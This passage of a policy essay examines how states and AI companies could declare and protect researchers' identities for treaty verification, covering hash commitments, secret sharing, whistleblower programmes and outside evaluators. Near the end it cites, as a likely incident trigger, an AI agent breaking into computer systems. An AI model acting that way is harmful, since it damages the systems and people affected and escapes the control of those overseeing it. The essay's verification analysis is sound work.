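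4. When an agreed trigger occurs, such as an unexplained record or a random check, the state hands over one entry with its secret value and the neighbouring hashes.
5. The inspectors recompute the top hash, and then check whether the entry is true.

A list of 400 people fits into a tree with 512 places, and the state can fill the other 112 with blanks to hide the exact number of staff. Opening any one entry requires nine neighbouring hashes.

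An entry can also have layers. In the North Korean design, the outer layer gives a site's location and type, along with a hash of an inner layer that lists the weapons stored there. For an employee, the outer layer could give the job and the inner layer the name. Inspectors could then check whether a plant employed a corrosion engineer without opening the inner layer.

Because staff come and go, the state would have to seal a new list regularly, perhaps every quarter. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each signed commitment include a hash of the previous one. The state then could not change earlier lists, for example by adding a scientist to last year's list after inspectors had discovered her.

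### Why each name needs its own secret value

A hash alone does not hide a name, because anyone can guess the name, calculate its hash and check for a match. Felten, one of the three designers of the treaty scheme, described this weakness in a 2012 post for the FTC, the American consumer protection agency. He wrote that a laptop could hash all of the billion possible US Social Security numbers in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee. By 2024, the FTC put the time at seconds.

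Names are even easier to guess. A foreign intelligence service that had a list of the country's 100,000 scientists and engineers could hash every name in 0.03 seconds, even if a billion guesses took five minutes, and compare the results with the sealed entries. Adding a job title and a site to each entry would add little protection. With 100 possible titles and 100 possible sites, there would be a billion combinations, the same number as in Felten's example.

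The secret random value prevents this. A 256-bit value has about 10^77 possibilities, so an intelligence service that guesses the right name still can't confirm it. Each entry needs its own value. If the state used one value for the whole list, opening one entry would reveal it, and the inspectors could then guess the other names. In the tree, opening the fourth entry also gives the inspectors the hash of the third, so they could immediately test guesses for the third name. An inner layer that contains a name also needs a separate secret value, or anyone who has seen the outer layer can guess the name.

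### What else changes when the entries are people

Because North Korea's sites have fixed locations, Philippe and colleagues could lay a grid of 151,200 points over the country and give each point its own place in the tree, although they expected only 100 to 200 real sites. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could send the coordinates, and North Korea could prove whether the site was on the list without revealing any other entry.

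People have no coordinates, so a state could use national identity numbers instead, but nine-digit numbers would need a billion places. Philippe and colleagues mention other cryptographic structures that avoid storing a record for every empty place. Without such a structure, the state can prove that someone is on the list but not that someone is absent. Proof that someone is on the list is enough when inspectors meet an employee on site, because the state only has to produce her entry, but not when they ask about a scientist they have only read about, who may not be on it.

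An inspectorate that could ask about any number of names would eventually learn the whole list, so an agreement would have to limit the number of questions and require a reason for each.

Opening an entry is also harder to undo when it names a person. A government can eventually move its missiles after revealing where they are stored, but a scientist can't easily take on a new identity.

### Checking the list against the site

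A commitment proves only that the list has not changed since the state sealed it. The list may have been false from the start, and inspectors need different tests for wrong entries and for omitted people.

Suppose 420 people work at a laboratory and the state seals a list naming 400 of them. Inspectors could pick entries, ask the state to open them and meet the people named. But even if they opened every entry and found it correct, they would still have no sign of the other 20.

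To find the missing 20, inspectors have to start with the people at the laboratory. They choose 30 at random and ask the state to open the entry for each. The chance that all 30 are on the list is

(400/420) × (399/419) × … × (371/391) ≈ 0.22

so the inspectors have about a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one person whom the state left out. The table shows how this chance depends on the number of people checked and the number missing from the list.

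| People checked, out of 420 | Chance of finding someone if 20 are missing | Chance if 2 are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 5% |
| 30 | 78% | 14% |
| 60 | 96% | 27% |

The last column is more worrying. A state hiding a weapons team inside a civilian laboratory might leave only the team's two or three most important members off its list, and inspectors would probably miss them even after checking 60 people.

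Each check also exposes someone. If the outer layer included a badge number, inspectors could reduce the harm by opening only that layer and leaving the name sealed. But a manager could lend a listed colleague's badge to an unlisted worker, so the outer layer would also need something that ties the badge to the listed person, such as a photograph that inspectors may look at but not copy.

The calculation assumes that inspectors are equally likely to meet any of the 420 people, but they may be more likely to meet receptionists than night-shift technicians. An agreement would also have to define who counts as working at the site, since cleaners, contractors and visiting professors may be there during an inspection. In the United States, an agreement would need an express term to allow checks at the gate, because the law otherwise excludes people entering and leaving from such checks.

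### Staff who stay away and entries that are false

A state that expects an inspection can tell the 20 unlisted people to stay at home. If 15 do, 405 people are on site, five of them unlisted, and a check of 30 people has about a 32 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. If all 20 stay away, the chance is zero. This is the most serious weakness of the on-site check, and sealing the list more securely does not fix it.

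Short-notice inspections make it harder to hide staff, because 20 people can't leave a laboratory within an hour without leaving behind warm computers and half-finished experiments. Counting desks and lockers also helps. Repeated visits make cheating less worthwhile, since a team that goes home whenever inspectors arrive gets less work done. None of these measures helps if the state permanently moves the team to an undeclared building, which inspectors then have to look for.

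False entries are easier to catch. If 20 of the 400 entries describe invented people, or real people who have never worked there, a random draw of 30 has about an 80 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The state must not be able to predict the draw. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, UNIDIR (2025), proposed using publicly available random number generators to choose which missile silo a state should show to be empty. The same method would work here, as long as the state sealed its list before anyone drew the numbers.

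Catching a false entry still depends on documents that the state itself issues. A government that can list a fictitious nuclear chemist can also issue her a passport and send someone to impersonate her in an interview.

False entries could also hurt real people. A government might list a dissident as a weapons engineer, and she would not find out until somebody opened her entry. One remedy is to give all employees the secret value and neighbouring hashes for their own entries, so they can check them against the published top hash. That would help employees but not the dissident, who would have no reason to ask. Someone threatening an employee could also demand this information as proof of what the employee does.

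### Matching two lists without opening them

Hashing each entry with its own secret value hides both the name and whether the same person is on another list. If a corrosion engineer is on the sealed lists of a chemical plant and a pesticide factory, her two entries have unrelated hashes, so inspectors can't tell that they belong to one person.

Private set intersection can find such overlaps. *Advancement on Security Applications of Private Intersection Sum Protocol* (Athur Raghuvir, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a way for two parties, each with a set of items, to learn which items they share and nothing else about each other's sets. In one common version, each side turns its names into numbers and scrambles them with its own secret number. The two sides exchange the results, and each scrambles the other's list again with its own secret number. The order of scrambling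 doesn't matter, so a name on both lists ends up with the same value, while the other names stay unreadable.

The mathematics is well developed. *Secure and Scalable Circuit-based Protocol for Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2023) reports many efficient and secure methods for two parties. Some versions reveal only the number of matches, so inspectors could learn that two plants shared three employees without learning which three. Athur Raghuvir and colleagues built a prototype that lets states compare their voter lists.

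Arms control adds two difficulties. The first is that either side can cheat in the list it submits. An inspectorate, or a spy inside it, could submit the names of all 100,000 scientists in the country, and the matches would reveal the entire staff list. A limit on the size of each list would prevent this, and should be enforceable because many methods do not hide the size. *Private Set Intersection* (2019) calls hiding it a challenging problem. The state could leave the engineer out of the list it submits for matching, so the agreement would have to require proof that this list is the same as the sealed one.

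The other difficulty is that one government usually controls both plants. Callisto, an American non-profit organisation, faced a related problem when it designed an escrow for reports of sexual assault. Victims enter the name of the person who assaulted them, and nobody can read a report until a second victim identifies the same person (Rajan, Qin and colleagues 2018, *Callisto*). A victim's computer sends a disguised identifier for the accused person to a key server, which converts it into a random-looking value without access to the original identifier. The same identifier always gives the same value, so matching values in the database show that two reports name the same person without revealing who it is.

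An inspectorate could run a similar key server and have governments process every employee's identity number through it. The engineer would then get the same value at both plants, and the match could trigger the opening of her entries. But anyone who stole the server's key could try every identity number and identify everyone, a risk Rajan and colleagues acknowledge in their own system. They split the key between two servers with different administrators and limit how often anyone can query them.

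Callisto works because the victims report independently. A treaty system would rely on one government to report the engineer honestly both times, so, like coded identifiers, it would fail if that government gave her a second number. Private matching would be more useful between two governments that each keep their own records, for example to find a scientist who has worked in both countries.

### Who should hold the names

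In the basic scheme, the state keeps everything except the top hash. It can block an opening by refusing or by claiming to have lost the secret values. The inspectorate would then know that the state had failed to prove its list, but would not have the names. If the inspectorate must be able to get the names even when the state refuses, the state has to deposit an encrypted copy of the list with someone else.

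The state could give both the copy and the key to a neutral body, or divide the key among several holders. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a way to divide it. Suppose the key is the number 7. The state picks a random line that starts at a height of 7, such as one that rises by 3 at each step, and gives the three holders its heights after one, two and three steps: 10, 13 and 16. Any two holders can draw the line and trace it back to 7. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because a line from any starting height could pass through that holder's point. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, and they replace the line with a curve if opening the copy should require three or more holders.

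Shamir recommended the method for cases where "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests must cooperate", which is true of most arms control. The table compares the three arrangements, using a key that any three of five holders can reassemble.

| Who holds the key | Who can leak, besides the state's own officials | Who can block an opening |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Nobody, unless an intruder gets into its files | The state |
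| A neutral body | Its staff, or an intruder | The body, or a host government that can put pressure on it |
| Five holders, any three of whom can open | Any three acting together | Any three who refuse or lose their shares |

If all five holders must agree to open the list, a leak takes all five, but any one of them can block an opening, deliberately or by accident. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research annulled an election because decrypting the votes required all three parts of a key and one trustee had lost his. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that the association would rerun the vote with a key that any two of the three trustees could reassemble. That protects against one lost part, but it also lets two dishonest trustees open the votes.

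Spare copies are not always enough either. In March 2026, officials in the Swiss canton of Basel City could not open 2,048 electronic votes. They tried three USB sticks with the correct code and none worked, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026). Swissinfo also reported that prosecutors later found signs that raised an initial suspicion of electoral fraud. In a dispute between governments, an unexplained failure like this would look like sabotage to one side, whatever the cause.

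When three holders reassemble a split key, they can read everything it protects, so the state should encrypt each entry with its own key. The holders also can't tell at first whether the encrypted file contains the real list or gibberish, so they would have to open a few random entries soon after the deposit and check them against the top hash.

The state is probably the best custodian for most lists of people. It already knows the names, so any other arrangement adds people who could leak them. A refusal to open the list also does less lasting damage than a leak, because inspectors can treat the refusal as a warning and demand access to the site, but a leaked name can't be made secret again. The case for split keys is stronger when the agreement has to survive a change of government, or when the state might destroy its records.

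### Pressure to open the list

Sealing a list does not settle who decides when to open it. After a crisis, powerful governments may demand every name at once, and a state that refuses will look guilty. If Iraq had had a sealed list of its weapons staff in 2002, the Security Council could have ordered it to open all of it.

Software can't remove this pressure. *Smart treaties* (2025), which examines treaties written as self-executing computer code, concludes that automatic enforcement is hardly possible and that a trusted third party has to arbitrate. A program can detect that the same identity value appears on two lists, but people have to judge whether satellite images are good evidence of a hidden laboratory, and other governments will lobby them.

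The design can still limit how much anyone reveals under pressure. Callisto designed its system so that its employees never hold a key to the identifying data, because a court could otherwise order them to use it. Only outside lawyers can read the reports, and only after a match. Legal privilege protects what they read. Similarly, if a neutral body stored an encrypted list without its key, its host government could seize the file but not read it. An agreement could also cap the number of entries anyone may open each year, and a government could exceed that cap only by openly breaking the agreement.

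### The sealed list as a target

The top hash is of little use to a thief, because 256 bits are far too few to contain 400 names and the secret values prevent anyone from using the hash to test guesses. The full list is more dangerous to lose. A government that had kept its staff records in separate ministries would have to combine them to seal them, and anyone who stole the combined list would have everyone's name and job. Keeping the list at home does not guarantee its safety, since Israel stole Iran's archive from inside Iran.

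A thief can take an encrypted copy of the list today and wait for better methods of breaking the encryption, perhaps while the people listed are still working. Hash functions also become less secure over time, but they usually fail in a different way. Researchers have found two documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. Such a weakness could undermine the proof that the list has not changed, but it does not by itself reveal names. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions, so that the proof holds as long as one of them remains secure. Each side could then choose a function it trusts.

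The tree also lets a state avoid gathering all the names in one place. Each site could seal its own staff list and send only the resulting hash to the capital, where officials would combine the hashes into the top hash. A thief who broke into one site would get only the names of the people who worked there. However, nobody in the capital could check the full list for errors before the state committed to it.

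## Personnel declarations in an AI agreement

No AI agreement yet requires governments to declare their researchers. However, people designing possible agreements expect verifiers to interview researchers, protect informants and notice when specialists disappear to work on a secret project. These tasks require personnel information, but seldom a full list of names.

### What the proposals ask of researchers

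Much of the work on verifying limits on AI is about computer chips, because companies need thousands of specialised ones to train the most capable systems. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites many papers on checking what those chips are doing, including Harack and colleagues (2025). But a state that hides its chips still needs people to run them, and those people may tell others about them.

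*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, three of which rely on people instead of hardware: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. All three depend on how hard it is to keep a large group silent. Developers' papers name 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. The three methods need little new technology, so governments could start them at short notice. Baker and colleagues are less sure how well they would work against a state that confined a violation to a few loyal, closely watched people.

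Under the proposed whistleblower programme, the inspected state would regularly send employees to a building near their workplace that the verifiers had secured. There, an employee could report a violation in private, or use a supervised computer to compare the employer's declarations with what the employee knew. Without reading the declarations, the verifiers would take a hash of them to check that the employee had seen the same text that the state had declared elsewhere. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that a long conversation would not reveal who was a whistleblower.

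The state could cheat by sending impostors or leaving out the people who know most. Baker and colleagues suggest looking up visitors' publications and social media, testing whether they know what their job requires, and comparing the declared number of staff with what is normal for such work. Only the first check needs names.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants to halt the race to build AI far more capable than people, has drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban some AI research and allow other research only under monitoring. Verification would rely on intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers, which MIRI considers manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. A division of the treaty's inspectorate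 would maintain relationships with researchers whose projects were close to banned research, so it would have to know who they were.

MIRI acknowledges that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers, but argues that uncontrolled superintelligence carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. That argument concerns society as a whole and doesn't reduce the danger to the people on the list. Governments have wanted to know who their rivals' specialists are for reasons other than verification. In the Alsos Mission, one of the precedents in the MIRI draft, Britain and the United States captured German nuclear scientists at the end of the Second World War, partly to keep their knowledge from the Soviet Union.

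An earlier catalogue, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. It recommends neutral settings and safety guarantees for interviews, and asylum for whistleblowers.

Scher's paper lists 28 verification methods. Under some of them, organisations and individuals likely to do banned research would have to declare themselves to the verifiers. They might then have to accept resident auditors and monitoring software on their work devices. A company might also have to file regular statements that no banned research was under way, signed by five or more employees from different divisions. Scher expects that penalties for banned research could include prison, so a list of qualified researchers would also be a list of possible suspects. He warns that without safeguards, governments could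 misuse some of these methods for political repression.

The proposals differ on who should attend an interview. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee it to guard against misconduct, while Baker and colleagues want employees to be able to talk to verifiers privately. An official who attends can stop an inspector from probing for trade secrets, but also hears everything the researcher says. Baker and colleagues would protect secrets by limiting verifiers to questions agreed in advance. Employees could tell their employer afterwards if an inspector had pressed them for more. This seems better for the researcher, because no official has to be present.

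### What each purpose requires

A state would declare no staff for banned research, so it could declare only those working on restricted research, which the agreement allows under monitoring.

Inspectors can choose whom to interview from a list of posts with codes, because they only need to know which jobs exist on which projects and have a way to draw people at random.

Protecting whistleblowers requires collecting less information about them. The inspectorate needs the report, a way to check it and a way to reply. It may also need to confirm that the informant works where she claims to. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) describes one way to handle her identity, in which the institution that receives the report replaces her name with a pseudonym and stores the link between them in a protected vault. Only designated investigators may open the vault, and it records every access. Under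 a treaty, the inspectorate would have to keep this vault, because the informant needs protection from both the state and her employer.

Informing can be dangerous. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) randomly samples 30 people from public lists of notable whistleblowers in many industries. More than 90 per cent were insiders, and about four-fifths of those were mid-level employees or executives. Four of the 30 received death threats, three of them employees of private companies. Notable cases are probably worse than average, and the sample cannot include anyone who stayed anonymous. For rewards, Scher points to the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, but a sudden payment of that size could identify the informant.

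Counting the staff on restricted research requires only a total for each project. If the agreement limits that total, the state could instead declare that the project is under the limit.

The hardest task is detecting that specialists have moved to a secret project, because the secret project will not file a declaration. Inspectors can see only that people have left the declared laboratories, so they need the number who leave each year and some lasting way to recognise a person who turns up elsewhere.

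| Purpose | Least information that would do | Role-based declaration | Aggregated declaration | Escrowed declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to interview | Job, project and a code for each person | Good | Poor, because it lists nobody to choose | Workable if inspectors can open the job without the name |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Nothing about the informant beyond what she gives the inspectorate | Little help, and may narrow the suspects | Harmless, but no help | Some help, if she can use her own entry to prove where she works |
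| Counting staff on restricted research | A total, or a statement that it is under the limit | Works, but reveals more than necessary | Good for large projects | Useful for checking a disputed total |
| Detecting a move to a secret project | Yearly number of leavers, and a lasting way to recognise them | Works only if codes last from job to job | Can give a first warning | Good for following up a warning |

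None of the three forms suits every purpose, but a combination could work. The state would routinely declare totals, give the inspectorate a coded list of posts for interviews, and seal the names until the inspectorate has a specific reason to ask for one.

### A laboratory with 400 researchers

Suppose a company laboratory has 400 research staff, 25 of them on a restricted project.

A more detailed declaration would let inspectors question fewer people. If they knew only the totals and interviewed 20 of the 400 at random, they would have about a 73 per cent chance of meeting at least one person from the project. To meet five on average, they would have to interview 80 people. With a coded list that marked the project's posts, they could draw five of the 25 directly and interview no one else.

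The inspectors would also want to know whether any of the other 375 were secretly doing banned research. If six were, 20 random interviews would have only a 28 per cent chance of reaching at least one of them, and that person might lie. Any of the six could come forward unprompted, so whistleblowing matters more than interviews for this kind of violation.

To make that safe, the laboratory could send people on the visits that Baker and colleagues propose. If only the 25 people on the project team went, for half an hour each, the visits would take 12.5 hours a round, but anyone watching the door could photograph the whole team. Sending all 400 would hide the team completely but take 200 hours a round. As a compromise, the laboratory could send the 25 with 75 others, so that a watcher who guessed that a particular visitor was on the team would have only a one-in-four chance of being right.

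However, the laboratory must send the same 75 every time. If it chose a new 75 for each round, each of the 375 employees who did not work on the project would have a one-in-five chance of being picked each time. On average, 15 of them would be picked for both of the first two rounds, and three would be picked for all three rounds. Anyone who noted who came every time would have a list of about 28 people, of whom 25 worked on the project.

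Even with the visits, the content of an informant's report can identify her. If she describes a meeting that four people attended, her employer can narrow the source to those four. The inspectorate would have to check the claim by another route, such as requesting computer records, before asking the state about it.

The totals reveal less than the visits. If a stranger reads that 25 of 400 staff are on the project and guesses that a particular employee is one of them, the guess has a one-in-16 chance of being right. But if only 40 of the staff have the right background and the stranger knows which 40, the chance for any of those 40 rises above 60 per cent. Declaring only that the project is under a limit of, say, 30 would barely change these odds, but it would stop readers from tracking individual arrivals and departures.

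Suppose that eight of the 25 leave within a year to join a secret project, and the laboratory replaces them. The totals are still 25 and 400. A list of posts shows no change either, because someone still fills every post. Only a count of leavers or a list with a lasting code for each person would reveal the departures.

Eight departures could still be normal turnover. If 15 per cent of staff normally leave each year, the project would lose about four people in an ordinary year, and eight or more about once every 40 years. An inspectorate that watched 40 such projects could therefore expect about one false alarm a year.

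That is few enough to follow up. The agreement could let the inspectorate ask questions whenever a project lost eight or more people in a year. The state would first use the codes to show which of them had joined other declared laboratories. If eight people had left and five of them had done so, inspectors would need to open only three sealed entries and ask to meet those three people. One might have retired and refuse to meet the inspectors, which would be her right. The agreement should make clear that her refusal is not evidence of a secret project.

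A careful cheat could avoid the alarm by keeping the eight on the payroll while they worked elsewhere, or by staffing the secret project with new graduates whom no laboratory had declared. Random checks of who is at work would help with the first method, but a declaration of existing staff would not help with the second.

### When AI systems do the research

Inspectors learn less from headcounts as AI systems take over more of the work. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

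These are Anthropic's own figures, and Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings. Humans supervised the work that Claude led, and the share of code is a poor measure of who had the ideas. But if the figures are roughly right, a laboratory could cut its restricted project from 25 people to ten and still do more research than before. Under a limit on headcount, the laboratory would then appear more compliant even though its research had sped up.

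Baker and colleagues accept that automation would weaken verification through people, but reply that some people would probably remain, including leaders, staff who build and maintain data centres, and those who oversee the AI systems. An agreement should therefore define the relevant staff more broadly than researchers, because a technician who notices an undeclared hall full of chips may know more about a violation than a scientist. Scher adds that watching AI systems closely raises fewer legal and ethical objections than watching people, but warns that once AI systems can do such research themselves, a secret project will need only chips.

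Baker and colleagues also mention training AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. They acknowledge that the people in charge could remove that behaviour, though those people might then reveal that they had done so.

The objection is decisive against counting researchers as a measure of research capacity. It is weaker against whistleblowing, which needs only one person who knows of a violation and is willing to report it. But if automation cuts a team from 25 people to five, a whistleblower becomes one of five suspects instead of one of 25. The remaining staff would need better protection as they became more important to verification.

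### Small teams, privacy laws and public names

Staff totals give little anonymity to people on small teams, and the least to the rarest specialists. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States had 100 to 200 researchers in hardware security, the expertise needed to defeat monitoring devices built into chips. Perhaps a handful of groups did very good work on attacking hardware, and they all knew each other. If a declaration listed a "hardware security researcher" at a named company, others in the field could probably identify the person.

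Even a list of posts reveals too much about such people. The state could give them vaguer titles and seal the details. Inspectors could ask to see the details if they found signs of tampering.

Privacy laws are a more practical obstacle. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the transfer of personal data to other countries and international organisations. China has its own conditions for sending personal data abroad, and the United States has a mixture of federal and state laws. European law generally still treats coded records as personal data for anyone who can use the key, so replacing names with codes does not solve the problem. A company with laboratories in three countries might therefore be able to hand over a staff list in one but not another.

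Governments can change their laws to carry out a treaty, as the United States did for chemical and nuclear inspections. Both laws exclude personnel data unless the international agreement requires it. An AI agreement would have to specify which data it requires, or each government could decide for itself. Storing sealed lists in the country where people work would keep most of the data from crossing a border. The agreement could set one standard for the small transfers that remained, at least as strict as the strictest member's law.

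Confidentiality rules would still be useful for people whose names companies have already published. The public list of Gemini's 1,254 contributors shows who worked on a finished model, but not who is on a restricted project now, where they sit or what they told an inspector.

The public lists are also incomplete. OpenAI's paper thanks Microsoft's cloud staff without naming them as contributors, and Baker and colleagues expect such lists to leave out many people who could report a violation, including data-centre and supplier staff. The lists would also go out of date. Scher suggests that verifiers review some research before publication, which could lead companies to publish less and so name fewer people. A researcher who started work after the agreement took effect might never be named publicly, in which case a leaked declaration would be the first disclosure of their role.

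One advantage of public names is that an inspectorate can use them to test a declaration without asking for new information. If a prominent author of papers on AI training works at the laboratory and no post on the coded list fits her, inspectors have a reason to ask why.

### Which existing rules would carry over

Several of the chemical weapons rules would suit AI laboratories with little change. Under the ban on recording incidental information, inspectors would leave a name on a whiteboard out of their notes. The OPCW's written limits on what each employee may see, and its logs of who has opened a file, would also work for a coded staff list. Its rule on classifying documents that combine several sources would cover a file containing a researcher's code, project and interview notes. The option to leave documents on site suits AI companies particularly well, because most of their records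 are on internal computers that inspectors could read there.

The principle behind the IAEA's minimum-information rule would apply to an AI agreement, but some tasks require more information than others. An inspectorate searching for a secret project could argue that it needed every qualified researcher's employment history. The agreement would have to set a separate minimum for each purpose, as the table above does, or the search for secret projects would justify collecting everything.

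The OPCW identifies facilities by code, which conceals them because the world has thousands of chemical plants. The same practice would probably fail to conceal AI companies, because only a few train the most capable systems and anyone could work out which of them had 400 researchers. The OPCW must also supply declarations to any member that asks. Adopting that rule would be worse, because a list of AI specialists is valuable to every government trying to build an AI industry, including those that don't suspect a violation. Members should get at most the inspectorate's conclusions and rounded totals.

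The rule that confidentiality belongs to the state would cause the most trouble. The state is often also the employer in a nuclear programme, but AI researchers usually work for private companies, which may want to find a whistleblower for their own reasons. Researchers may also be foreigners. If a Chinese citizen worked at an American laboratory, both governments might have reasons to pressure her, yet the chemical weapons rules would give the United States control of her record.

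To protect the people named, an agreement would need several rules that neither regime has:

- **A separate class for personnel information**, which a state could not lower or publish without the consent of the person concerned.
- **A ban on other uses.** Governments could not use declared names for recruitment, sanctions, immigration decisions or prosecution for research that was legal when the person did it.
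- **A duty to warn.** If a list leaked, the inspectorate would have to tell everyone on it directly, without waiting for the state.
- **A right to complain** to a body outside the inspectorate and to seek compensation from a fund that members paid into in advance.
- **A date for deletion.** Codes would have to last long enough to reveal a move between laboratories, but not for a whole career. A limit of about three years after someone leaves restricted research might be reasonable, since methods in the field change quickly.

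The ban on other uses would be the hardest to enforce. Once a government has read a name, nobody can prove why it later approached that person. Withholding names from governments would protect people better than banning other uses. The ban would still help if an official misused a list openly, for example by citing it in a visa refusal.

A treaty also cannot bind intelligence agencies, which both Scher and Baker et al. expect to do much of the searching for secret projects. These agencies would compile their own lists of researchers under their own rules. A declaration that names few people at least avoids confirming which of their guesses are right.

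### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

By December 2026, companies had gone further than governments in letting outsiders talk to AI researchers, but only voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to give independent evaluators employee-level access. In October, the company took in six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their findings.

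Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six independent evaluators as they would with colleagues, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR employees on other projects with the company cannot see the team's work. This need-to-know rule resembles the IAEA's and protects employees' names along with the team's other information. But the reported exclusions do not include staff names, so the evaluators can presumably see who did what. METR had proposed a day earlier that AI developers allow private interviews with staff. Its approach to investigating incidents also includes interviews, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

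On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo can report the refusal.

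This condition could expose an employee. To ask for confirmation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard, and if only three people knew it, OpenAI can guess who talked. Apollo could reduce the risk by asking about several matters at once, or by looking for the same evidence in documents first.

In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which carries a CNBC report. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, this kind of fear would also discourage staff from using a treaty's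 whistleblower programme.

### The White House accord and the US-China dialogue

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, has no rules on personnel data. Under the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company commits to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company can therefore decide whether its auditor may interview staff and what happens to the interview notes.

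The accord leaves open whether these steps will become law. A new government body, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), which means by about the start of February 2027. To make outside audits compulsory, lawmakers would then have to settle the questions about interviews that the accord leaves to the companies.

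The United States and China have agreed only to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They announced both in September, with the next exchange due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The second article quotes both governments, and neither quoted statement mentions inspections, declarations or researchers.

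On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had said the dialogue was established but the channel was still being set up. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. His remarks do not show whether the November exchange had taken place.

Personnel names are most likely to pass between the United States and China through the incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be one likely trigger for a warning. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how the governments protected sensitive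 information.

A company's report to its own government might well name the engineer who was running the agent. The other government needs to know which systems are at risk and how to stop the agent, but not the engineer's name. The two sides had not specified what information they would share, according to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology news site. They could protect the engineer by agreeing on a standard form with no space for a name, and protect their duty officers by listing an office instead of a person as the point of contact.
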